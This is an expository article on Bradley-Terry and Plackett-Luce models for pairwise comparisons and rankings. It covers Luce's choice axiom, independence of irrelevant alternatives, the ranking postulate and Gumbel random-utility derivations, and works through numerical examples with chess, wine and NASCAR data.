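# Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models for partial and incomplete rankings, and Luce's choice axiom

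## What do the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models say?

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce are probability models for comparisons. Bradley-Terry covers contests between two items, such as a chess game or a taster's choice between two wines, and Plackett-Luce extends it to rankings of any length. Both assign each item a positive number called its worth. An item with higher worth tends to win or rank near the top, and the worths determine how often upsets happen.

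In practice, people usually start with results and estimate the worths that best account for them. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list uses in journal citations, animal behaviour, wine tasting, university rankings, chess and the development of large language models. What worth means depends on the case. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, give an athlete's ability and a product's attractiveness as examples. Other writers call the same number strength, skill, merit or rating.

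### Two items

Let wᵢ stand for the worth of item i and wⱼ for the worth of item j. The Bradley-Terry formula is

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

where P(i beats j) is the probability that i wins when the two meet. "Beats" can mean winning a match, or it can mean that a judge prefers i to j. Each item's chance of winning is its share of the worth in play. The formula leaves no room for draws, since j wins with all the remaining probability, although Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes two older extensions that add them.

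If four items A, B, C and D have worths 4, 3, 2 and 1, then A beats B with probability 4/7 (about 0.571). A beats D with probability 4/5, so even the weakest item beats the strongest one time in five.

Multiplying every worth by the same positive constant c changes none of this, because the constant cancels:

c·wᵢ / (c·wᵢ + c·wⱼ) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Only the ratios between worths affect the predictions, so worths of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give exactly the same predictions as 4, 3, 2 and 1. Worths also don't show whether any of the items is good, since four superb wines and four undrinkable ones could have identical worths. To get definite numbers, an analyst has to fix the scale by convention. Hunter makes the worths add up to 1, which would turn the four above into 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Ernst Zermelo, the German mathematician who first published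 the model, made the worths of his chess players add up to 100.

Many authors prefer to work with the logarithm of the worth, uᵢ = ln wᵢ, which goes by the name of utility. Worths have to be positive, whereas a utility can be any number, and that makes calculation easier. The utilities of A, B, C and D are about 1.386, 1.099, 0.693 and 0. Putting exp(uᵢ) in place of wᵢ, and then dividing top and bottom by exp(uᵢ), gives

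P(i beats j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero, about 0.73 at 1 and about 0.88 at 2, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. A's utility exceeds B's by 0.288, and σ(0.288) is 0.571, the same 4/7 as before. Multiplying all worths by c adds ln c to every utility and leaves their differences unchanged. Only the differences matter, so the analyst again needs a convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common ones: making the utilities sum to zero, or setting one chosen item's utility to zero.

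For example, Hunter estimated drivers' utilities from the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. With one driver's utility set to zero, the estimates were 2.08 for M. Martin and 1.83 for T. Stewart. The difference of 0.25 gives Martin a 56% chance of finishing ahead of Stewart in any race they both enter.

The ratio wᵢ / wⱼ is the odds of i over j, and odds multiply along a chain. A's odds over B are 4 to 3 and B's odds over C are 3 to 2, so A's odds over C must be 4/3 × 3/2, or 2 to 1, even if A and C have never been compared. This is very convenient when results are sparse, but it is also a strong assumption. With four items, the model sets all six pairwise probabilities using only three free numbers (four worths, less one for the arbitrary scale). Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as an example that no worths can fit, because worths always order the items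 from strongest to weakest, whereas rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock.

### A whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as repeated choice, or sequential selection, in which somebody picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. For example, an urn might hold ten balls, with four marked A, three B, two C and one D. Somebody draws a ball, and its letter takes first place. They then remove every ball with that letter and draw again for second place, continuing until every letter has a place.

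A comes first with probability 4/10. That leaves six balls, three of them marked B, so B comes next with probability 3/6. C then beats D with probability 2/3, and D is last because nothing else remains. The ranking A, B, C, D therefore has probability

4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133

For the general formula, number the n items by their place in the ranking, so that item 1 came first and item n last. With the sign ≻ meaning "ranks above",

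P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ n) = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₙ) × … × wₙ₋₁/(wₙ₋₁ + wₙ)

The numerator of each factor is the worth of the item being placed, and the denominator is the total worth of all items not yet placed, including that item. The last place is left out because its factor would be wₙ/wₙ = 1. With two items, the only factor is the Bradley-Terry formula. Multiplying every worth by the same constant leaves each factor unchanged, just as it did for pairs.

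In utilities, the first factor is

exp(u₁) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₙ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂)) + … + exp(−(u₁ − uₙ)))

and the later ones have the same form with fewer terms. This is the logistic function with an extra term for each extra rival. For A's first place it comes to 1 / (1 + 3/4 + 2/4 + 1/4) = 1/2.5 = 0.4, as it should.

Four items have 24 possible orders, whose probabilities add up to 1. The most likely order is A, B, C, D, but its probability is only about 2/15. The reverse order, D, C, B, A, has probability 1/10 × 2/9 × 3/7, a little under 0.01, so it is one fourteenth as likely.

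Turner and colleagues describe another way to extend the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings, which Mallows proposed in 1957. It multiplies the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the pairs in a ranking, then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all possible rankings add up to 1. When A, B and C are the only items, Plackett-Luce gives the order A, B, C a probability of 4/9 × 3/5 = 0.267, and Mallows' version gives it 0.296. Under Plackett-Luce, the probability that A ranks above B is 4/7 (0.571) whether or not C is in the ranking, and Hunter proves that this holds for any number of extra items. Under Mallows' version, adding C raises that probability from 0.571 to 0.593, so the choice of model matters when combining rankings of different lengths.

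### The kinds of data

Real data often do not give a complete ranking of all the items. The main kinds of incomplete data are listed below, with A, B, C and D as the items under study.

| Kind | What it records | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | which of two items won | A wins a chess game against B |
| Groupwise comparison | a judgement on three or more items at once, either a single choice or an order | a taster tries B, C and D and picks C |
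| Complete ranking | an order of all the items under study | a judge puts all four in the order B, A, C, D |
| Subset ranking | a full order of only the items on offer | a judge who sees only B, C and D ranks them C, B, D |
| Top-k ranking | the first k places, with every other item lower | a voter puts A first and C second out of all four |

The categories overlap a little, since any order of three or more items is also a groupwise comparison. Subset rankings are common in sport and judging. Hunter's examples are judges at a fair who each see only a few entries, and the NASCAR season, in which 87 drivers took part in at least one of the 36 races but only 43 started each race.

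Subset rankings and top-k rankings are easy to confuse because they can look identical. Suppose a record reads "A, C". If the judge saw only those two items, the record gives no information about B and D. If the judge saw all four items and named the best two, it shows that B and D both rank below C. Turner and colleagues point out that the two cases need different formulas, and that most software handles only one of them. The term "partial rankings" adds to the confusion, because Turner and colleagues use it in their abstract for complete rankings of subsets, while Fang and colleagues illustrate it with a ranking that reveals only the first few places.

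### Where the models came from

Zermelo wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs play each other more often than others, according to David and Edwards (2001) in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*. Counting wins, with draws as half-wins, is an obvious way to rank players when everyone plays everyone else equally often, but otherwise it can give too much credit to a player who has met mostly weak opponents. Zermelo wrote down the formula for pairs and looked for the playing strengths (*Spielstärken*) that made the actual results most probable. He tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Its winner, Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion, later wrote to him in appreciation. Glickman dates Zermelo's paper to 1928, while David and Edwards, like many others, date it to 1929.

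The psychologist Louis Thurstone had published a similar model for pairs in 1927, using the normal distribution instead of Zermelo's logistic. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results once fitted to data. Hardly anyone pursued the subject for about the next 25 years. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at Zermelo's formula as a way to compare experimental treatments, and it has carried their names since. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, in Rasch Measurement Transactions, quotes a passage in which they already recommended judging differences on the logarithms of the ratings. Glickman found a brief citation of Zermelo from 1955, but David and Edwards say that statisticians in general learned of his paper only in the mid-1960s. By then American chess had adopted Arpad Elo's rating system, which uses the same formula,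 though Elo apparently didn't know of Zermelo either. On Elo's scale, A's odds of 4 to 1 over D correspond to a gap of about 241 points.

Sources disagree about who first proposed the formula for rankings of three items. Hunter credits it to Pendergrass and Bradley in 1960. Dansie (1988), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, credits it to Bradley and Terry, and says Pendergrass and Bradley studied the pair-by-pair formula instead. The general case is due to the statistician Robin Plackett. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, set up a series of models, from one in which all orders are equally likely to one with a free parameter for nearly every order. What people now call the Plackett-Luce model is the first in the series after the equal-chances model. For four items it has 3 free parameters, and Dansie counts 11 in the next model, where pairs of items can influence each other,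 and 23 in the last. Writers often connect Plackett's paper with horse racing, and *Bayesian inference for Plackett-Luce ranking models* cites it for that application, but the data in Plackett's summary are about voting at elections and "beanstores". According to Dansie, the votes came from council elections in England and Wales.

The Luce in "Plackett-Luce" is the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose 1959 monograph started from an axiom about choice probabilities rather than from worths. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) describes the axiom as a plausible constraint on choice probabilities that an experimenter can observe. Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability of choosing an item from a subset equals its probability in the larger set divided by the subset's total probability there. In the example, A has probability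 0.4 when all four items are on offer, and A and B together have 0.7, so A's probability when only A and B are on offer must be 0.4/0.7, which is 4/7 again.

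## What does Luce's choice axiom say, and why does it produce worths?

Choice probabilities that come from worths always satisfy Luce's choice axiom, as in the example where 0.4/0.7 equals 4/7. Luce proved the less obvious converse, that any system of choice probabilities that satisfies the axiom and contains no zeros must come from worths. Anyone who accepts the axiom therefore has to accept the formula for first choices, even if they don't believe that items have hidden numbers.

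### Three conditions

Let P(i from S) be the probability of choosing item i when S is the choice set. If S is part of a larger choice set T, let P(S from T) be the probability that the choice from T is one of the items in S. The choice axiom is then

P(i from T) = P(i from S) × P(S from T)

for every item i in S. Dividing both sides by P(S from T) gives the version in which an item's probability in the subset is its share of the subset's total.

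That share is also a conditional probability, the chance that somebody picked i from T given that they picked something in S. The axiom equates it with the chance of picking i when only S is on offer. If a taster chooses from wines A, B, C and D and takes either A or B, then under the axiom the chance that it was A is the same as if only A and B had been poured. No rule of probability guarantees this, so the axiom is a claim about how people choose.

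Positivity means that no choice has probability zero. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, assume it only for pairs, because the axiom then extends it to larger sets. To see why, suppose that nobody ever chooses i from T, and let j be any other item in T. Applying the axiom to the pair {i, j} gives

0 = P(i from {i, j}) × P(j from T)

The first factor is positive, so P(j from T) must be zero. But the same argument applies to every j, and the choice probabilities can't all be zero because they must sum to one.

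Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a condition on odds. If S and T both contain i and j, then

P(i from S) / P(j from S) = P(i from T) / P(j from T)

Under positivity, IIA and the choice axiom are equivalent, and the proof is short. Sources disagree about who showed this. Lambrecht (2020), in *Independence of Alternatives in ranking models*, writes that Luce proved only that the axiom implies IIA, and credits the full equivalence to Breitmoser in 2019, while Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite a lemma in Luce's 1959 book.

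### From the axiom to worths

Let T now be the set of all items, and suppose the axiom holds. To get P(i from S) and P(j from S), we divide P(i from T) and P(j from T) by the same number, P(S from T). That number cancels in the ratio, so the odds of i over j in S equal their odds in T. S can be any choice set containing both items, so their odds are the same in every such set, which is IIA.

For the other direction, Lambrecht starts from IIA and fixes one item j in S. For every item i in S, IIA gives

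P(i from S) = c × P(i from T), where c = P(j from S) / P(j from T)

The number c is the same for every i. Summing over the items in S gives 1 on the left and c × P(S from T) on the right, so c = 1 / P(S from T). Substituting this for c in the equation gives the choice axiom.

Worths now take one more line. Choose any positive constant k and let wᵢ = k × P(i from T). Substituting this into the axiom, k cancels and

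P(i from S) = wᵢ / (the sum of the worths of all items in S)

When S is a pair, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. When S is the set of items not yet placed, it is one factor of the Plackett-Luce formula, although the axiom alone doesn't establish that people build rankings by repeated choice.

An item's worth is the probability of choosing it from the full set, multiplied by a positive constant that the analyst chooses and applies to every item. If the worths add up to 1, A's worth of 0.4 is its probability of being the first choice out of all four items.

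The worths are also unique up to that scale. If numbers vᵢ give the same predictions, then vᵢ divided by the total of the v's and wᵢ divided by the total of the w's both equal P(i from T). So every vᵢ is the same multiple of wᵢ.

In practice, the full set of items may never appear together. For example, no race in the 2002 NASCAR season included all 87 drivers. An analyst can instead pick a reference item, give it a worth of 1, and set every other item's worth equal to its odds of being chosen over the reference. Under IIA this gives the same worths as before, apart from scale.

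### How much the axiom rules out

The axiom is very restrictive. Just as three free numbers fixed all six pairs of four items, n − 1 free numbers fix all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n items. The reduction is greater when larger choice sets are included. Yellott counts 2ⁿ − (n + 1) choice sets with at least two items, which is 1,013 for ten items. Describing the choices from all of those sets would take 4,097 free probabilities without the axiom, which reduces them to nine.

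Under the axiom, pairwise choice probabilities determine the choice probabilities in any larger set, because an item's probability is 1 / (1 + the sum of its rivals' odds over it), as in the calculation of A's first place. If C's odds over B are 2 to 3 and D's odds over B are 1 to 3, then the probability of choosing B from all three is 1/(1 + 2/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. A company that had tested its products only in pairs could predict each one's market share when all are sold together, but the prediction would depend entirely on the axiom.

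The pairs also constrain one another. By the product rule, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 3/2 and 7/3, and their product is 7/2, so A must beat C with probability 7/9, or about 78%. If A instead beats C 72% or 90% of the time, no worths can fit all three pairs exactly.

Hamilton and colleagues describe another way to read the product rule, which Luce and Suppes gave in 1965: circular results are equally likely in both directions. For example, suppose A, B and C have worths 4, 3 and 2, and each pair plays one independent match. The probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 4/7 × 3/5 × 1/3 = 4/35. The probability of the opposite cycle, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, is 3/7 × 2/5 × 2/3, which is also 4/35. One or the other happens nearly a quarter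 of the time.

Hamilton and colleagues report an argument for the rule that Jech made in 1983. Suppose i and k never meet, but each plays j once. Jech counts a win for i over k if i wins and k loses, a win for k over i if i loses and k wins, and no verdict otherwise. The odds that a verdict favours i are then exactly the odds of i over j times the odds of j over k. Jech concluded that there was only one correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The argument shows why multiplying odds feels natural, but it can't show that i would beat k that often if they met.

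The product rule implies strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. This follows because both odds are at least 1, so their product, the odds of A beating C, can't be smaller than either. If the two probabilities are 60% and 70%, strong stochastic transitivity only requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time, whereas the product rule requires exactly 7/9. Moderate stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition, requires at least 60%.

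Strong stochastic transitivity rules out cycles in the probabilities, such as rock-paper-scissors, but it allows the circular results above, which come from luck in individual matches.

Strong stochastic transitivity is not strong evidence for the axiom, though, because Thurstone's model with normal noise has the same property. If people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, Yellott's formula for Thurstone's model gives a 78.2% chance of choosing A over C, while the product rule gives 77.8%. An experimenter would need a very large number of trials to tell these apart.

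For data on pairs alone, the product rule is enough to guarantee that worths exist. Choose a reference item r and let each item's worth be its odds over r. The odds of i over j then equal the odds of i over r times the odds of r over j, which is wᵢ/wⱼ. But the product rule doesn't restrict choices from three items, so those choices can violate IIA even when the pairs satisfy the rule perfectly. Real data often include some pairs and some larger sets, with many sets missing. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out that neither classical result covers this situation, and give conditions that do, including when some probabilities are zero.

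### Options that nobody chooses

Positivity can be unrealistic. When two identical train tickets are available at £20 and £30, nobody buys the £30 one. But some people will buy it when the only alternative is a coach.

Worths can't describe this. If the £30 ticket has zero probability against the £20 ticket, its worth must be zero, so it would also lose to the coach every time. Echenique and Saito (2017) object in *General Luce Model* that in the ordinary model, an item that people never choose when some rival is present can't have a positive probability in any other choice set.

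Dropping positivity and keeping the product form of the axiom, which Luce used in 1957, leads to a different oddity. Suppose all three options are on offer. Nobody chooses the £30 ticket, because the £20 ticket is there. The axiom also requires

P(£30 ticket from all three) = P(£30 ticket from {£30 ticket, coach}) × P({£30 ticket, coach} from all three)

The left side is zero and the first factor on the right is positive, so the last factor must be zero, which means that nobody takes the coach either. Applying the axiom again, to the £20 ticket and the coach, shows that nobody would choose the coach over the £20 ticket. It is absurd for this to follow from the fact that people don't overpay for identical tickets.

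Luce's 1959 axiom has a second part that avoids this problem. Horan (2018) states it in full in *Threshold Luce Rules* and notes that Luce later described it as "often ignored". The product formula applies only when, for every pair in the choice set, each item has a positive probability of being chosen over the other. If people never choose some item x over some item y, then x can be deleted from any choice set that contains y without changing the probabilities of the remaining items.

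In the example, the £30 ticket is removed from the choice whenever the £20 ticket is available. Suppose people choose the £20 ticket over the coach two times in three, and the coach over the £30 ticket two times in three. Worths of 4 for the £20 ticket, 2 for the coach and 1 for the £30 ticket fit both probabilities. When all three are on offer, the £30 ticket is removed, and people choose the £20 ticket with probability 2/3 and the coach with probability 1/3.

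Horan defends Luce's treatment of zeros, which critics at the time thought artificial, on the grounds that it leads to a natural model when combined with another condition Luce proposed. Under that condition, if x beats y at least half the time, y beats z at least half the time, and at least one of those wins is certain, then x is certain to beat z. In the resulting model, each item has a worth and a range of values around it. A chooser first discards every item whose range lies wholly below another's, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their worths. The £20 ticket's range lies above the £30 ticket's, while the coach's range overlaps both.

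Most work on rankings assumes positivity, as Yellott does. This is usually harmless for chess players or wines, where upsets are always possible. Even a driver who lost all 36 races might have won a 37th, so a record of no wins does not imply a zero probability of winning. The assumption is harder to defend when one option is worse than another in every respect.

### Arguments for the axiom

Luce's own argument, as Hamilton and colleagues summarise it, starts from choices made in stages. People often narrow a large set of options to a smaller one, perhaps several times, before making a final choice. Luce accepted that when the decision is complicated, the result probably depends on how they group the options along the way. For a simple two-stage decision, he argued that the grouping shouldn't matter, so the product P(i from S) × P(S from T) should be the same for every S that contains i.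 When S is T itself, the product is P(i from T), so it must equal P(i from T) for every other S too.

With the four wines, a taster might first decide between {A, B} and {C, D}. A's chance is then 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4. Grouping them as {A, D} and {B, C} gives the same chance, 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4. The argument is appealing when the options are simple and separate. It is less appealing when the groups mean something to the chooser, such as red and white, since people may well choose the colour before they think about individual bottles. Luce made an exception for complicated decisions, which could include many everyday choices.

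Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues later defended the axiom. They sought to make precise Luce's 1977 remark that its greatest strength was perhaps as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". They prove that the product form without positivity is equivalent to two conditions together. The first, deterministic rationality, is that the items with any chance of being chosen are the best ones on offer according to a fixed order of preference, which may contain ties. The second, consistent tie-breaking, is that the probabilities of the tied items keep their proportions when the choice set shrinks.

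For instance, suppose A and B tie for best, C and D tie below them, and the worths are still 4, 3, 2 and 1. From all four, the person picks A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7, and never picks C or D. From {B, C, D}, they always pick B. From {C, D}, they pick C with probability 2/3.

This elegant result explains exactly how the axiom relates to ordinary rational choice, but it supports Plackett-Luce less than it appears to. Under positivity, every item has some chance of being chosen from any set that contains it, so all items tie for best and deterministic rationality imposes no restriction. Only consistent tie-breaking remains, and that is then the choice axiom itself. Anyone who doubts the axiom has just as much reason to doubt the tie-breaking condition. The interpretation is also awkward for ratings. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that the tie-breaking numbers could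 reflect past experience and mental associations unrelated to how good the options are, whereas a chess rating measures a player's strength.

Yellott derives the axiom from an assumption that is easier to accept. Suppose somebody is offered one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and later one drink from ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of their taking coffee should be the same both times. The choice axiom implies this, but this assumption does not in general imply the axiom. Yellott shows that it does if each item has a fixed utility plus independent random noise from a common distribution, and the person takes the item with the highest total. These conditions are a substantial extra assumption. The drinks assumption also covers only cases where every option is multiplied equally, and adding nine coffees alone is a much harder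 case for the axiom.

Worths can also be derived from other assumptions, which is useful mainly because it gives a sceptic different assumptions to test. *Odds supermodularity and the Luce rule* (2021) derives them from positivity and a strengthened form of regularity. Regularity is the condition that adding an option never makes another option more likely. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, start from an independence assumption about rankings.

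### Arrow's condition of the same name

The economist Kenneth Arrow also has a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which causes much confusion. Luce described his axiom as a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote a 1973 paper by Ray that puts the two in different categories. The confusion arises partly because two conditions carry Arrow's name.

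One concerns a single person who chooses without randomness. If they choose A from a large set, they should still choose A from any smaller set that contains it. This is the deterministic rationality in the theorem above, for the case without ties, and it is the version that Luce's axiom resembles. The irrelevant alternatives are the options the person wouldn't have chosen. Under positivity there are no such options, so Lambrecht reasonably wonders what "irrelevant" means in Luce's version.

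Arrow's voting condition, from his impossibility theorem, applies to rules that combine many voters' rankings into one. It requires the combined order of A and B to depend only on how each voter orders A and B. Suppose five voters rank three candidates, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Three voters rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the first three voters switch to A, C, B, no voter has changed their order of A and B, but A now beats B by 6 points to 4. The points system therefore violates Arrow's condition.

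The three candidates stayed the same throughout that example, and it involved no probabilities. Luce's IIA concerns how the odds of a choice behave when the set of options changes. A voting rule can fail Arrow's condition whether or not the voters' choices satisfy Luce's, and Arrow's theorem is not an argument for or against fitting a Plackett-Luce model to their ballots.

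## Does the choice axiom justify ranking by repeated choice?

The choice axiom alone does not justify ranking by repeated choice. It restricts how often people choose each item first from any choice set, but not which item comes second or third. To reach the Plackett-Luce formula, Luce also assumed that people rank items by repeated choice, which he called the ranking postulate. This extra assumption is easy to miss. Turner and colleagues, for instance, present the ranking formula as a consequence of Luce's axiom, and introduce the postulate only by remarking that one can view a ranking as a sequence of independent choices.

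### Luce's ranking postulate

For four items, the postulate is

P(A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D) = P(A from {A, B, C, D}) × P(B from {B, C, D}) × P(C from {C, D})

with a similar product for every other order. Every factor is an ordinary first-choice probability, the one that would apply if those items were the only ones on offer. The postulate therefore makes two claims about the person ranking. Their next choice depends on which items are left but not on the order in which they picked the earlier ones, and having picked the earlier ones doesn't change how they choose among the rest. A judge who gets tired and places the last few wines carelessly breaks the postulate, even if all their first choices obey the axiom.

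*On L-decomposability of random orderings* (Csiszár, 2009) shows that ranking probabilities have this product form exactly when, once we know which items took the top places, their order is independent of the order of the rest. For example, if we know that A and B took the first two places, learning which of them won doesn't change the probability that C beat D.

Any choice probabilities can go into the product, whether or not they satisfy the axiom. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) uses this to turn models of choice into models of ranking, and a choice model that satisfies IIA becomes Plackett-Luce. Even without the axiom, the postulate simplifies the model greatly. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so an unrestricted model has 3,628,799 free probabilities. By Csiszár's formula, the postulate cuts this to 4,097, the number needed to describe first choices from every subset of the items.

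Mallows' pair-by-pair model satisfies the postulate but not the axiom. Suppose A, B and C have worths 4, 3 and 2. Once A has taken first place, B beats C with probability 3/5, just as in a direct contest, and the same is true of the remaining pair if B or C comes first, so repeated choice holds. But the odds of A over B for first place are 40 to 27, or about 1.48, compared with 1.33 when only A and B are available, so first choices violate IIA.

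### IIA and independence of alternatives

The opposite can also happen. In an example from Lambrecht, A beats each of B and C two times in three, and B and C are evenly matched. When all three are on offer, only three of the six possible orders occur. The table compares his probabilities with those of Plackett-Luce for worths of 2, 1 and 1.

| Order | Lambrecht's example | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
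| A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, A, C | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1/12 |
| C, A, B | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1/12 |

In both columns A comes first half the time, and B and C each come first a quarter of the time. These odds match those in the pairwise choices, so IIA holds. But in Lambrecht's example A ranks above B with probability 3/4 (from the orders A, B, C and C, A, B), whereas A beats B with probability 2/3 when C is absent. Under Plackett-Luce the probability is 2/3 with or without C. The postulate fails in his example because B always comes second when A comes first, although B and C are equally likely to be chosen when A is absent.

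Luce motivated IIA with the idea that adding or removing other items should not affect a comparison between two. Lambrecht argues that a different condition captures this idea better: the probability that i ranks above j is the same in every set that contains both. Lambrecht calls this condition independence of alternatives. It concerns which of two items ranks higher, whereas IIA concerns which item comes first.

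Neither condition implies the other. Suppose somebody draws letters from the urn as before, but gives last place to the first letter drawn, second-to-last place to the next new letter, and so on. Adding balls for other letters doesn't affect whether A or B is drawn earlier, so independence of alternatives holds. But IIA fails once there are three letters with unequal numbers of balls.

Lambrecht connects the two conditions through an assumption he calls order consistency. It requires that the probability that j comes second, given that i came first, equal the probability that j comes first when people rank the same set without i. His formula uses the joint probability that i comes first and j second, but he can't mean this, because summing over every j would then make every item certain to come first. Stated with the conditional probability, order consistency is the ranking postulate applied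 to second place.

For three items, IIA and order consistency together imply independence of alternatives. If i or j comes first, IIA gives i the same odds over j as when only those two are compared. If the third item comes first, the odds that i rather than j comes second are also the same as in the pair.

Lambrecht states this result for sets of any size, but longer rankings need the same condition at every place, not just the second. Suppose people rank any two or three items completely at random, but when they rank four, they fill the first two places at random and put the last two items in alphabetical order. IIA and order consistency hold, yet A ranks above B with probability 7/12 instead of 1/2. Under the full postulate, the argument for three items repeats down the ranking until somebody picks i or j. So A ranks above B with probability 4/7 under Plackett-Luce, however many other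 items there are.

Independence of alternatives also lets us calculate an item's average place from pairwise probabilities alone. Lambrecht shows that this average is the number of items minus the sum of the item's probabilities of beating each rival. A's average place among the four wines is 4 − (4/7 + 4/6 + 4/5), or about 1.96. The calculation also works for Thurstone's normal model, even though that model violates IIA.

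### Rankings from random arrival times

Another way to justify Plackett-Luce is to find a natural process that produces its rankings. Suppose items arrive at independent times and are ranked in order of arrival. Each time follows an exponential distribution, so an item that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving in the next minute however long it has already taken. Each item's rate of arrival equals its worth. If the rates are per hour, A takes 15 minutes on average and D takes an hour.

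The probability that item i arrives first is

∫ wᵢ exp(−wᵢt) × exp(−(sum of rivals' worths) × t) dt = wᵢ / (sum of all worths)

with the integral running over all times t from zero upwards. The first part is the probability density of i arriving at time t, and the second is the chance that no rival has arrived by then. So A arrives first with probability 4/10. At that moment B, C and D are no closer to arriving than they were at the start, so the race for second place begins afresh and B wins it with probability 3/6. These are the factors of the Plackett-Luce formula. The ranking postulate now follows from the process and needs no separate assumption.

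The same process is also a random utility model. An arrival time with rate wᵢ is E/wᵢ, where E is an exponential time with rate 1. Taking the negative logarithm gives

−ln(E/wᵢ) = uᵢ − ln E

which is the item's utility plus random noise. The noise, −ln E, has a Gumbel distribution, also called double exponential: the probability that it is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)). The earliest arrival has the highest total, so sorting the items from highest total to lowest produces a Plackett-Luce ranking. For two items, the difference between two independent Gumbel noises follows the logistic function, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Yellott credits Eric Holman and Anthony Marley with proving that Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom for choice sets of every size.

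*Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) interprets the hidden variables as utilities when people state preferences, and as performances when competitors race. Since two continuous variables are never exactly equal, the model can't produce ties. *Scalable Bayesian nonparametric regression via a Plackett-Luce model for conditional ranks* (2015) points out that the formula for the order of arrival is also the "partial likelihood" of Cox's proportional hazards model, a standard tool for analysing survival times.

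Arrival times also explain why it doesn't matter whether a judge ranks only the items on offer or ranks everything and then deletes the others. B's and C's arrival times are the same whether or not anybody records A's. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) calls this property context independence.

*Leading the field* (2014) mentions a quite different process with the same outcome, the Tsetlin library. Readers borrow books from a single shelf, one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the books' worths, and return each book to the front. The books therefore end up ordered from most to least recently borrowed. In the long run, this order follows Plackett-Luce.

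### When one ranking determines every choice

In the arrival model, people choose from a subset whichever item they rank highest. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) shows that this natural link between choices and rankings, together with the choice axiom, implies the postulate for three items but not for four.

With three items, B ranks above C either because B comes first or because the order is A, B, C. Therefore

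P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = P(B from {B, C}) − P(B from {A, B, C})

For worths of 4, 3 and 2, this is 3/5 − 3/9 = 4/15, and the Plackett-Luce formula also gives 4/9 × 3/5 = 4/15. The two calculations agree for the other orders too. Lambrecht's example doesn't contradict this, because his pairwise probabilities don't come from the same rankings as his three-item probabilities.

With four items, Yellott constructs rankings in which every item in a choice set is equally likely to be chosen, so the axiom holds with equal worths. Twelve of the 24 orders have one probability, the other twelve have another, and the two probabilities add up to 1/12. In the most extreme case, twelve orders have probability 1/12 and the rest never occur. Then C must come third if A is first and B second, but D must come third if B is first and A second. No experiment on first choices could reveal this, because the choice probabilities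 are the same as when all 24 orders are equally likely.

Bamber and colleagues avoid the problem by stating their axiom directly in terms of rankings. Their axiom, independence from the past, applies when the items are divided into two groups, S and T. It requires the order within T to be independent of the event that the items in S take the top ranks in a particular order. This axiom alone implies Plackett-Luce. It also implies the choice axiom if people choosing from a subset pick the item they rank highest.

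Yellott's four-item example violates the new axiom, because C is certain to beat D when A is ranked first and B second, but beats D only half the time overall. Independence from the past is a demanding condition, but an analyst with enough complete rankings could test it without separate choice experiments.

### Which kinds of noise satisfy the axiom?

The axiom does imply the postulate under stronger assumptions about noise. Yellott's drinks argument uses what he calls a Thurstone model, in which each option has a fixed utility plus independent noise from a common distribution. He proved in 1977 that if such a model satisfies the axiom for both pairs and triples, its noise must be Gumbel. Its rankings then follow Plackett-Luce.

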